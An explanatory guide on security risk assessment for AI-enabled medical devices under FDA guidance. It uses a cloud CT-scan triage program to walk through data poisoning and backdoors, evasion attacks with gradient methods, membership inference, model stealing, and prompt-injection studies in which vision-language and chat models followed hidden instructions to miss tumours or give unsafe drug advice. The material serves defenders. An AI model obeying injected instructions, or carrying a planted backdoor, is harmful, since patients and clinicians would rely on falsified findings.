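# Security Risk Assessment for AI-Enabled Devices: How Likelihood, Explainability and Severity Bear on the Choice of Controls

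## What is a security risk assessment of an AI-enabled device?

In a security risk assessment, the maker of a device asks how someone could attack it, how easily they could do so and how much damage would follow, then decides what to do about each possibility. Makers of medical devices in the United States do this partly to guide their own design decisions and partly for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates those devices. A device that contains an AI model needs the same assessment as any other connected device, plus some attention to attacks specific to AI models. Published lists of these attacks are long. Some of the attacks won't apply to a given product, and few teams could build defences against all of them, so much of the assessment consists of deciding which ones apply and which to address.

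### The device and the model inside it

The term "AI-enabled device" comes from FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers. FDA defines a model as a mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from new input data. A device is AI-enabled if at least one of its software functions uses a model to achieve its intended purpose. The term covers the whole product, so a security risk assessment also has to include the parts that don't use AI, such as the login page and the database.

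One example of an AI-enabled device is a cloud program that reads CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. A hospital sends a head scan over the internet to the manufacturer's server. A model on the server computes a score for suspected bleeding, and the program moves high-scoring scans to the top of the radiologist's worklist.

Before release, the manufacturer's engineers trained the model. They ran many past scans through it, each with a radiologist's verdict attached, while an algorithm adjusted the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the scores agreed well enough with the verdicts. During inference, which comes after training, the model takes a new patient's scan and produces a score. If the model is locked, its parameters change only when the manufacturer releases a new version. An outsider who uploads strange scans to a locked model may get strange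 scores back, but does not change the model.

### Threats, vulnerabilities, controls and residual risk

A threat is a circumstance or event that could harm the device, its data or people through unauthorised access, alteration, disclosure or denial of service. For the CT program, one threat is that a criminal encrypts the files on the server and demands a ransom. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat take effect, such as an administrator account with a guessable password.

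A control is a measure that makes an attack harder, limits its effect or reveals it. A second login factor would make the ransom attack harder, a backup copy of the server would limit its effect, and an alarm on unusual logins would reveal it. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and it never falls to zero. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's main guidance on the subject, bases its case for managing security risk on the premise that no device can be completely secure.

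### The steps of an assessment

The team begins by describing the system. It draws diagrams of the components and their connections, and keeps inventories of the assets and connections. In *Medical Device Cybersecurity*, a guide for manufacturers from the consulting firm Innolitics, Giese (2026) defines "asset" broadly. Assets can include patient images, log files, security keys, backups, source code and update files. For the CT program, they also include the training scans and the file of model parameters. The entry for each connection records what passes along it (data, code or commands) and how each end proves its identity to the other. The description must cover more than the product, because FDA wants makers to assess the device within what it calls the medical device system, which includes the hospital's network, other connected devices and the server that delivers software updates.

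Next the team lists the threats, usually by threat modelling. Engineers go through the device description part by part, write down what could go wrong at each point and propose countermeasures. FDA lets the maker choose the technique but asks it to explain the choice and document its assumptions. FDA suggests one severe assumption, that an adversary already controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay traffic. The threat model should also cover the device's supply chain, manufacturing, maintenance and retirement, all of which a traditional safety analysis might miss.

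Then come the ratings. The team gives each threat one rating for how readily an attacker could carry it out and another for how bad the result would be, and looks up the pair in a matrix that marks which combinations are acceptable. As Giese advises, the scales and thresholds should fit the particular device and the place where people use it, and the team should justify every rating. Four words need keeping apart here:

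- Likelihood is how probable it is that an attack will happen in a given period.
- Exploitability is how readily an attacker could carry out an attack, given the access, knowledge, tools and time it needs.
- Severity is how bad the consequences would be if the attack succeeded.
- Explainability is how far people can account for why a model gave a particular output.

FDA asks for exploitability instead of likelihood because past incidents give no sound basis for calculating the odds of the next one. Explainability looks like a similar term, but it does not measure how easily an attacker could compromise a device. A radiologist might be able to trace every score a CT model produces even if the model is protected by a guessable password.

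Once it has the ratings, the team decides on controls. FDA prefers that makers eliminate or reduce known vulnerabilities through design. If a device is already on the market and a full redesign isn't possible, the maker should consider compensating controls, which work around the weakness, for example by isolating the device from the rest of the network. The maker can also transfer some risk to the user, for example by telling the hospital that it must run a firewall, but only after assessing that risk and explaining it properly. For some threats, the right decision is to add no controls and record why.

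Last, the team rates each threat again with the controls in place, records the residual risk, and decides whether it is acceptable. Suppose the ransom attack on the CT program started with high ratings for both exploitability and severity. A second login factor lowers the exploitability but not the severity, because an attacker who gets in anyway can do just as much damage. The record should show that the severity is still high. All of this goes into a security risk management report, in which a reader should be able to follow any threat from the threat model through its ratings and controls to the test showing that the control works.

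How much of this a device needs depends on its security risk. FDA gives the example of a simple thermometer with no connections, for which a short assessment may find limited risks and call for few controls. If the same thermometer is connected to a network, or used in a loop where its reading drives a safety-critical machine, the maker has considerably more to do. Security risk can also differ from general software risk. A program whose errors would be dangerous may give an attacker very little to exploit, and the reverse also happens. The assessment also needs updating as the device changes. If a maker adds a network connection to an existing product, Giese advises revisiting the system boundary, the threat model, the ratings and the tests.

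### Why security and safety have separate files

Device makers managed safety risks before hacking became a concern. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for the safety risks of medical devices, they identify hazards, estimate how probable and how severe the resulting harm would be, and reduce the risk. FDA recommends a separate security risk assessment alongside the safety risk assessment, even though adding attackers to the existing list of hazards would take less effort.

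One reason is that safety and security risk management cover different harms. Safety risk management deals with physical injury, damage to property or the environment, and care that is delayed or missed because a device is unavailable. Security risk management also covers harm to data, privacy and operations. The other reason is that the two estimate risk differently. A safety engineer can often ask how frequently a part fails. An attacker causes the sequence of events deliberately, so a failure rate is of little use and the security team asks how hard the attack would be.

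The CT program offers an example of each kind. If an intruder copies several thousand scans from the server, with the patients' names, and sells them, the scores and the patients' treatment don't change. The theft doesn't fit naturally in a file organised around physical injury, but it is still a serious security risk. If the intruder encrypts the server, scans stop getting scores, the worklist falls back to the order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed waits behind routine cases. That risk belongs in both the safety and security risk files. FDA cites a similar event, a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go to another hospital.

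The second case is why the files have to connect. A security team may understand the intrusion well but not know what an hour's delay does to a patient with a bleed. FDA therefore asks makers to state in their applications how they pass security risks into the safety assessment. Information also passes from the safety assessment to the security assessment, because a control for one kind of risk can create a risk of the other kind. If the CT program locks an account after three wrong passwords, it slows down an attacker, but it may also shut out a tired radiologist at night. Two industry documents, AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96, describe how to connect the two processes.

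FDA has grown stricter about the separation. Giese says the agency used to be more open to a combined process and that his firm once recommended one for simple devices. He now tells clients not to combine them, citing FDA's 2023 guidance and its electronic application template, which calls for a "separate, parallel, and interconnected" security process. Keeping the processes separate creates a second set of documents that someone has to keep consistent with the first.

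### What is law and what is recommendation

The binding rule on device cybersecurity is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022 and which took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", meaning devices that include software the maker has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The cloud CT program qualifies. According to Giese, some products that look offline also qualify, because FDA reads "ability to connect" broadly enough to cover a device whose only port is a USB socket.

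Anyone who applies to market a cyber device must submit plans for handling vulnerabilities found after release, and a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. The maker must also design, develop and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Failing to meet this last requirement is a prohibited act under the same statute.

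FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, whose current form took effect on 2 February 2026, is also binding. It incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires makers to document a process for managing risk. Neither the statute nor the regulation prescribes a method for rating a threat.

Makers turn to FDA's cybersecurity guidance for method. The final version, issued on 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. It sets out the agency's current thinking but is not binding. "Should" in an FDA guidance means that something is recommended, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance covers more devices than section 524B, including those with software but no network connection, and FDA expressly says that its security objectives may apply to devices containing AI. In practice, the recommendations are harder to set aside than their legal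 status suggests. Giese, whose firm makes its money from FDA applications, lists fourteen documents in the core cybersecurity package that FDA expects, and a maker who leaves one out should expect to explain why.

The guidance on AI-enabled devices has a weaker standing. FDA issued it on 7 January 2025 as a draft, for comment only, and its recommendations will represent the agency's current thinking only once it is final. In July 2026 FDA's web page still labelled it "Draft" and "Not for implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the annual publication plan of FDA's device centre, put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents that FDA will publish as resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that finalising the guidance is now among the agency's top priorities for the coming twelve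 months. It was therefore still a draft at the start of October 2026, and its place on the new priority list does not guarantee a publication date, since one of the seven final documents on that list was carried over from the year before.

In the meantime, a manufacturer can use the draft's seven example threats to AI models, including data poisoning and data leakage, as a fair indication of what FDA reviewers may ask about. The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance is in force for the assessment itself and applies to the CT program as it does to any other device with software.

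## What are the AI-specific threats, and what does each require of an attacker?

FDA's draft guidance names seven examples of AI risks that a cyberattack can cause or worsen: data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Poisoning and evasion are methods of attack. Data leakage is a result that an intruder can cause in many ways. Overfitting, bias and drift are faults that also occur in models nobody has attacked. An engineer who treats the list as seven separate attacks will count some of them twice, because poisoning the training data is also the usual way to cause bias on purpose. It helps more to ask, for each item, what the attacker would need access to, what they would need to know and when they would need to act.

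### Access, knowledge and timing

The vocabulary for these questions comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information. The taxonomy has one branch for predictive models, which output a class or a number, as the CT program does, and another for generative models, which produce text or images.

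For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at inference and the source code. A fifth capability, query access, only lets the attacker submit inputs and see the outputs. They also consider attackers who can alter training examples but not their labels. For the CT program, a hospital technician with a login has query access, and someone who breaks into the hospital's image archive controls the inputs. To alter the training data, an attacker would have to break into the manufacturer's systems or work at one of the hospitals that supply scans.

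A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they use the system's normal interfaces. Researchers run white-box attacks mainly to test the worst case. A white-box result should therefore worry a manufacturer more if each unit it sells contains the parameters than if they stay on its server.

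FDA lists its seven items only as examples, and the NIST taxonomy includes others. In an energy-latency attack, for instance, someone with ordinary query access submits inputs that make the model use far more computation than usual, which slows the service for other users.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the model misbehaves. Suppose an attacker adds scans that show bleeds to the CT program's training set with the verdict "no bleed". The training algorithm cannot tell false verdicts from true ones, so the finished model gives low scores to some real bleeds. If the attacker spreads the false verdicts at random, the model becomes less accurate overall, and the manufacturer will probably notice this in testing. Vassilev and colleagues add that this simple method may require a large percentage of poisoned examples.

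A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training scans and labels them "no bleed" whatever they show, so the model learns to associate the mark with a low score. It still scores ordinary scans correctly, so it passes its tests and fails only when the attacker puts the mark on a patient's scan. In the 2017 BadNets experiment, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first of its kind, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. To use this type of backdoor, the attacker has to act both during training and when the device is in use. It is the only attack in the taxonomy's predictive branch that requires control of both training data and later inputs.

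An attacker who can supply scans but not verdicts would need a "clean-label" attack, which usually takes more poisoned examples. A dishonest employee at a supplying hospital could be in this position if the manufacturer's own radiologists write the verdicts. Attackers who know the training method can also compute their poison by searching for the examples that would do the most damage to a model trained on them. This may require white-box access to the model and its data. Attackers who know less can compute the poison for their own model and hope that it also works on the target.

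Researchers have been uncertain how much poisoned data an attacker needs, particularly for large language models. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, but for a very large model even a small percentage is more text than an attacker could practically supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested fixed numbers of documents instead. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

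The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by 50 after the trigger. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

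The experiment assumed that the attacker could already alter a set number of training examples at will. This is a fairly weak assumption for language models that learn from the public web, since anyone can publish a web page, but a much stronger one for a CT model trained on scans from hospitals under contract. The figure of 250 also doesn't transfer to image models, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. But the result does undermine the argument that a large training set will dilute a little bad data until it does no harm. A manufacturer who wants to rely on dilution should test it on its own model.

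The poison can also arrive inside a model that someone else trained. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that clinical researchers often build on shared language models such as BioBERT, trained on biomedical articles, and GatorTron, trained on clinical records. A manufacturer who builds on a shared model inherits any poison in it. Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it. When Souly and colleagues continued training some of their poisoned models on clean text, the backdoors faded slowly and at different rates. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "latent" backdoors, designed to survive retraining of a model's last few layers.

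Attackers can also exploit federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together. Each hospital keeps its patient data on site and sends parameter changes to a central server. A malicious participant can send harmful changes directly, without poisoning any data.

Poisoning attacks have to take place before or during training, so nobody can poison a locked model by using the device. Devices that keep learning from their users' data are exposed throughout their working life. Some manufacturers lock the current model but collect scans from the field to train the next version. Malicious scans can't poison the current model, but they may end up in the next version's training set.

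### Overfitting, bias and drift as attacks

Engineers usually encounter these three as quality faults, and test and monitor for them as such. FDA's draft covers drift under performance monitoring, as something that happens when patients, diseases or input data change, and again under cybersecurity, as something an attacker could cause. A fall in accuracy can look the same on a monitoring chart whether a hospital has bought a new scanner or an intruder has changed a setting.

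A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new patients. This often happens by accident if the training set is small or training goes on too long. An attacker needs access to the training data or the training code to cause it deliberately. They could fill the data with near-copies of a few scans, or disable the rule that stops training in time. An overfitted model does badly on new scans, so the attacker would also have to hide the fault from the manufacturer's tests, perhaps by copying the test scans into the training set.

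FDA describes deliberate overfitting in one sentence and doesn't explain how an attacker would cause it. An attacker with enough access to cause it could instead plant a backdoor, which would be more precise and harder to find. An assessment that already covers poisoning therefore gains little from a separate entry for deliberate overfitting. Overfitting also matters for privacy, because an overfitted model retains more detail about its individual training records.

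A biased model makes more errors for one group of patients than for another, often because the training data included too few of them. An attacker can cause such bias deliberately through subpopulation poisoning. The attacker chooses a group by shared features, such as patients over 80 with a metal implant, and falsifies the labels only on training scans from that group. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this takes minimal knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the group. A small group therefore takes few poisoned examples to target, and the resulting errors hardly affect the model's overall accuracy. To find them, the manufacturer would have to test that group separately.

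FDA mentions other ways an attacker could use bias. They could worsen the existing bias in a pre-trained model by fine-tuning it on skewed data. They could also exploit a known bias by aiming altered inputs at the group the model handles badly, which requires no access to training.

Drift is a change in a model's accuracy after release. Even a locked model can drift, because the scans it receives may change. An intruder could cause drift in the CT program by altering the software that converts a hospital's scans before upload, so that the scans get slightly darker every week. They would need lasting access to that software but very little knowledge of the model. Each week's change might be small enough to pass as normal variation. FDA points out that users are less likely to notice a change in performance if the device is part of a highly automated process.

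If the manufacturer regularly retrains the model on recent data, slow manipulation can alter the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on live plant data because normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator collects that data. The retrained detector then accepts those signals as normal and misses the real attack later. A device that never retrains isn't open to this second form, but it is still exposed to slow changes in its inputs unless no outsider can affect them.

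### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters its input. The change is usually small enough that a person would still interpret the input correctly. Researchers often state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original scan, y is the correct verdict and f is the model. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the scan. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's score moves away from the correct verdict. No pixel may change by more than ε, so a small ε keeps the change hard to see. In another version of the problem, the attacker picks a specific wrong verdict and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

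Such small changes can work because they add up over many pixels. Take an artificially simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the image has 512 × 512 (262,144) pixels and every weight is either 0.00001 or −0.00001. An attacker who knows the weights can lower the sum by about 2.6 by changing each pixel by one grey level in the appropriate direction. With the usual logistic conversion, this would reduce a scan's score for suspected bleeding from 0.90 to about 0.40. Random noise of the same size would typically move the sum by only about 0.005, because the increases and decreases would nearly cancel out. A model can therefore perform well on noisy scans and still be vulnerable to deliberate changes of the same size.

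Real image models aren't simple sums, but attackers can use the same idea. They compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a slight increase would make the model's error larger or smaller. The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by a small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and after each one brings the total change to each pixel back within ε.

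Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so these are white-box methods. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different versions of a scan and comparing the scores. This is still possible, though harder, if the device shows only its final decision. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, compute the change on it and apply that change to the real target, since different models often make the same mistakes. Researchers have also computed "universal" changes, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. An attacker with a suitable model to study could use one of these instead of computing a new change for every patient.

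Whichever method they use, attackers also have to get the altered input to the model. Against the CT program, an attacker would have to intercept the scan between the scanner and the server. FDA suggests assuming that the hospital network is hostile, which means assuming an attacker has this access. But that attacker could also delete the scan or replace it with a healthy patient's. Evasion is more useful than these simpler attacks mainly when the image still has to look right to the radiologist who reads it later.

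Some evasion attacks require no digital access. Vassilev and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a classifier to misread them, and another in which printed eyeglass frames misled a face recognition system. Strangers can put such objects in front of cameras in vehicles and public places, but they mostly lack that opportunity with a CT scanner inside a hospital. Attackers may be able to reach other medical sensors through their connections, such as the radio link a glucose monitor uses to send its readings.

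Evasion applies equally to locked models and models that keep learning, because it doesn't require changing the model's parameters. It doesn't apply if the attacker can't influence the input, as when a sensor inside a sealed device feeds the model over an internal wire.

### Model inversion, membership inference and model stealing

Model inversion attacks use a model's outputs to learn about its training data, and model stealing attacks use them to copy the model. FDA puts both in one entry and describes the attacker as using forged or altered data, but ordinary inputs can also work.

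In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. They might start with a blank image, adjust it repeatedly to raise the CT program's score for bleeding, and stop when the score is close to 1. If this works, the image shows features that the model associates with bleeding. It may not resemble any one patient's scan, because many patients contributed to those features. The risk is greater when each of a model's outputs corresponds to one person, as in face recognition.

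Membership inference answers a narrower question, whether a particular record was in the training data. It relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the records in the training set, often further than on similar new ones. The simplest test compares the loss with a threshold τ:

guess "in the training data" if L(f(x), y) < τ

Suppose the attacker has two scans that show a bleed, and the model scores them 0.99 and 0.80. A common loss for such scans is −ln p, where p is the model's score, so the losses are about 0.01 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would guess that the first scan was in the training data and the second wasn't. One measure of the test's quality is the share of training records it flags minus the share of other records it flags. If the model performs as well on new scans as on its training scans, the two shares are close and the test is little better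 than chance, but overfitting increases the difference.

Even a fairly good test for whether a record was in the training data can mislead an attacker when few of the candidate records were. If an attacker has 10,000 candidate records and 100 of them were in the training data, a test that flags 60% of those 100 and 10% of the rest will flag 60 records correctly and 990 incorrectly, so only about 6% of its positive results are correct.

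The attacker must already have the patient's scan and the correct verdict for it. They also need query access and some way to choose a threshold, for instance by training a similar model on other data. All they learn is whether the manufacturer used that scan for training. This may reveal almost nothing if the training data was a general set of head scans, but it reveals the patient's diagnosis if every training record came from patients with one stigmatised disease.

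To steal a model, an attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. The attacker doesn't need to know how the original works, but needs suitable inputs, such as head scans, and enough queries. The manufacturer loses the value of its work, and the attacker can use the copy to prepare white-box evasion attacks. Anyone who can read the parameter file can copy the model without querying it, which is a risk for devices that run their models locally because a buyer can take them apart.

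A device that gives outsiders no way to submit inputs or observe outputs isn't exposed to attacks that rely on querying the model. A pump that uses a model internally and shows only its status nearly meets this condition. Inferring training records reveals no personal information if the records don't describe people, as with scans of plastic test objects.

### Data leakage

Data leakage means that training or patient data is exposed, through the model or the systems around it. For many AI-enabled devices, the surrounding systems are the easier route. An attacker who guesses the administrator's password can copy the CT program's database without knowing anything about AI. Reading an unencrypted backup or a log file that contains patients' names doesn't require that knowledge either. FDA's definition covers both training and inference data, so it includes current patients' scans as well as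 those the manufacturer trained the model on years ago. The attacker can act whenever the data is accessible, including after the device has gone out of service.

Leakage through the model depends on what the model can output. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that extract pieces of training data from generative models. A language model trained on clinical notes might reproduce part of a note when asked the right question. A model that returns one score can't output a record, although membership inference may still reveal something about it. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that even if developers use cryptographic methods to keep the training data secret throughout training, the finished model may still reveal information to people who query it.

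An attacker can extract little personal information if the device keeps no patient data and the manufacturer trained the model without personal records. Locking the model does not reduce this threat, because fixed parameters can still contain traces of the training data.

### Prompt injection

The assessment of any device that contains a language model should cover prompt injection, although it isn't one of FDA's seven examples. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text, and nothing reliably separates the two. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in the material, and the model may follow it. If a hospital asks a model to summarise a referral letter, for example, an attacker could hide an instruction in the letter to leave out the patient's allergy. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can also follow instructions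 written inside a picture.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on four general-purpose models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. They used CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin and tissue-slide images from 18 patients, each showing a conspicuous tumour confirmed by tissue examination. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed this instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in a preceding image. In some images the writing was so small or low in contrast that a person would easily overlook it.

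Across 594 attacks, all four models proved susceptible. The share of tumours that they missed rose as follows:

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Hiding the instruction made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made the attack much weaker against the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of tumours when the writing was easy to see and 14% when it was low-contrast. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 58% of cases on CT images and 32% on ultrasound.

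The attackers in this experiment only had to change what the user submitted. They needed no mathematics and no access to the models' parameters. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add the instruction to an image before it reaches the hospital, for example on a disc from an outside radiology practice, or use a malicious browser extension to alter the request on its way to the model.

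These results are weaker evidence about authorised medical devices. The models tested were general-purpose ones from 2024, and even without an attack they missed between a sixth and two fifths of tumours that the researchers had chosen for being obvious. The differences between image types are also rough, since each type had three patients. The underlying weakness is more general, because these models work by following instructions in their input.

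Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, found an even higher success rate with text alone. They simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models, using a webhook, an automated message between programs, to simulate the injection. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 94.4% of trials. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide during pregnancy, the rate was 91.7%. The attacker must be able to insert text into the conversation, and the study didn't measure how hard that would be in a finished product.

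On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper specifically on medical devices with generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

A device without a language model isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. If someone writes "no bleeding" across a scan and sends it to the CT program, the model processes the letters as pixels. They might change the score, as any alteration might, but the model can't follow them as an instruction.

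### What each threat requires

The table separates some of FDA's entries where the attacker's needs differ. "Queries" means submitting inputs to the model and seeing its outputs.

| Threat | Stage | Access needed | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, general | Training | Training data or its labels | Little for false labels; the training method and data for computed poison |
| Data poisoning with a backdoor | Training, then inference | Training data, training code or a pre-trained model, and later the device's input | The trigger |
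| Deliberate overfitting | Training | Training data or training code | How the manufacturer trains and tests the model |
| Deliberate bias | Training; inference if the bias already exists | Training data for the chosen group, or that group's inputs | Features that identify the group; any existing bias |
| Deliberate drift | Inference; also retraining, if the device has it | Lasting access to the inputs | What normal inputs look like |
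| Evasion | Inference | The input, plus queries if the parameters are secret | The parameters, the answers to queries or a good substitute model |
| Model inversion | After training | Queries or the parameters | What type of input the model expects |
| Membership inference | After training | Queries | The candidate record, its correct label and a suitable threshold |
| Model stealing | After training | Many queries, or the parameter file | Suitable inputs for the queries |
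| Data leakage through surrounding systems | Any | An account, server, backup or log file | Ordinary intrusion skills |
| Data leakage through the model | After training | Queries | Which questions draw out stored data |
| Prompt injection | Inference | Any text or image that the language model will process | How to write an instruction |

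## How does this differ from assessing ordinary software?

Most of the assessment is the same. The CT program runs on a server, accepts outside files and checks passwords, and an attacker can exploit any of these whether or not a model computes the scores. The differences people usually cite, some more convincing than others, are the model's learned parameters, its training data, its statistical output and the lack of good public records about model weaknesses.

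### What stays the same

For both ordinary software and AI-enabled devices, the team has to plan for an attacker who deliberately looks for weak points. In an FDA example from ordinary software, a clinician comes across an occasional fault that the manufacturer judges rare enough to accept. An attacker who learns what triggers the fault could trigger it continuously, which might make the risk unacceptable.

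The system diagrams are also the same. FDA applies the same five security objectives to devices with and without AI: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates.

Many teams work through their diagrams with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that two Microsoft engineers drew up in 1999. For each component and connection, the team asks which of the six could happen there. The list works for the CT program's model as well as for the software around it:

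| STRIDE category | In the surrounding software | In the model or its data |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | An intruder logs in with a stolen password | An intruder poses as a hospital that supplies training scans |
| Tampering | An intruder changes a server setting | An intruder changes a training verdict, the parameter file or an incoming scan |
| Repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove) | Nobody can tell who deleted a file | Nobody can tell who changed a training verdict |
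| Information disclosure | An intruder copies the patient database | An outsider infers from the scores that a scan was in the training data |
| Denial of service | A criminal encrypts the server | A user submits scans that take the model unusually long to process |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have) | An ordinary user reaches the administrator's functions | No counterpart in the CT program; a hidden instruction could make a language model use access that the attacker lacks |

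STRIDE fits less well when the attacker never touches the system, as with the road-sign stickers, which involve no tampering with data inside the vehicle. STRIDE also doesn't help a team estimate how well an attack would work. A team that lists tampering as a threat to the training set still doesn't know whether an attacker would need to alter ten scans or ten thousand.

### Weaknesses in learned parameters

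In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a vulnerability to a few lines of code, such as a login routine that accepts an empty password. The engineer corrects those lines, tests the program and sends out an update. A backdoor in the CT model depends on many parameters that also help to score ordinary scans, so nobody can read the parameter file and pick out the part to delete. The manufacturer has to find and remove the poisoned scans, retrain the model and repeat the performance tests. In the meantime, it can go back to an older version if it has one it trusts.

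Repairs therefore tend to take longer. FDA recommends that manufacturers record how long they take to patch a vulnerability after identifying it, and for a model this interval includes retraining and retesting.

FDA recommends that manufacturers keep control of their source code throughout the device's life, for example through backups. For an AI model, they also need to keep the training scans, the verdicts and the training code, because the parameter file is like a compiled program that runs but doesn't let anyone rebuild a corrected version. A manufacturer that builds on someone else's pre-trained model may have none of these for the original training.

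Ordinary software has a similar problem with closed commercial components. A manufacturer that lacks a library's source code can't patch it, and has to wait for the supplier or replace the library. FDA asks manufacturers to plan for this, and the same kind of plan would suit a pre-trained model. Ordinary software has no equally close parallel to evasion. A login routine that accepted empty passwords will reject them once corrected, but some small pixel changes will usually still fool a retrained image model.

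### Training data and its suppliers

An ordinary program processes data, but the CT model was also trained on it. An intruder at a company that supplies training scans could therefore affect the device without entering the manufacturer's systems.

In *10x Coffee Talk* (2025), a discussion of FDA's AI draft recorded in February 2025, engineers at Innolitics, Giese's consulting firm, debated how realistic poisoning is. Matt Hancock, who led the discussion, saw little need to worry about it in the firm's usual projects, because developers check the training data and don't import it automatically over a network. Joshua Tzucker replied that training scans usually pass through several parties first, such as a data vendor and the people who remove patients' identities, and that someone could tamper with them there, just as attackers tamper with software components. Hancock agreed that this was another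 possible route and said he had been thinking only of devices that retrain themselves.

Ethan Ulrich described how a data broker could poison a model by adding a faint noise pattern to every scan that shows cancer. The model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of cancer. If the test scans come from the same broker, they contain the pattern too, and the model gets excellent results. Reece Stevens suggested getting training and test data from different suppliers. This should expose Ulrich's pattern, because the model would do worse on scans without it. Using different suppliers wouldn't expose a backdoor, which doesn't affect results on ordinary scans. Another suggestion was to check the dataset against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data. A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so it can't detect earlier poisoning.

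AI adds training data to what must be protected, but much of the process for protecting it already exists. The quality standard that FDA enforces requires manufacturers to control their suppliers. Bimba Shrestha pointed out that manufacturers already use checklists to vet cloud providers and vendors of off-the-shelf software, and could extend those checklists to cover data. Tzucker thought accidents were more likely than attacks. For example, a vendor's watermark could become associated with a diagnosis by chance. Using separate suppliers would help guard against accidents as well as attacks.

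### Correct behaviour as a matter of statistics

If a dose calculator multiplies two numbers wrongly even once, it has a bug. The CT program's specification might only require it to flag at least 95% of bleeds, so it can miss one and still be working as intended. A single missed bleed is therefore almost no evidence of whether someone has interfered with the program.

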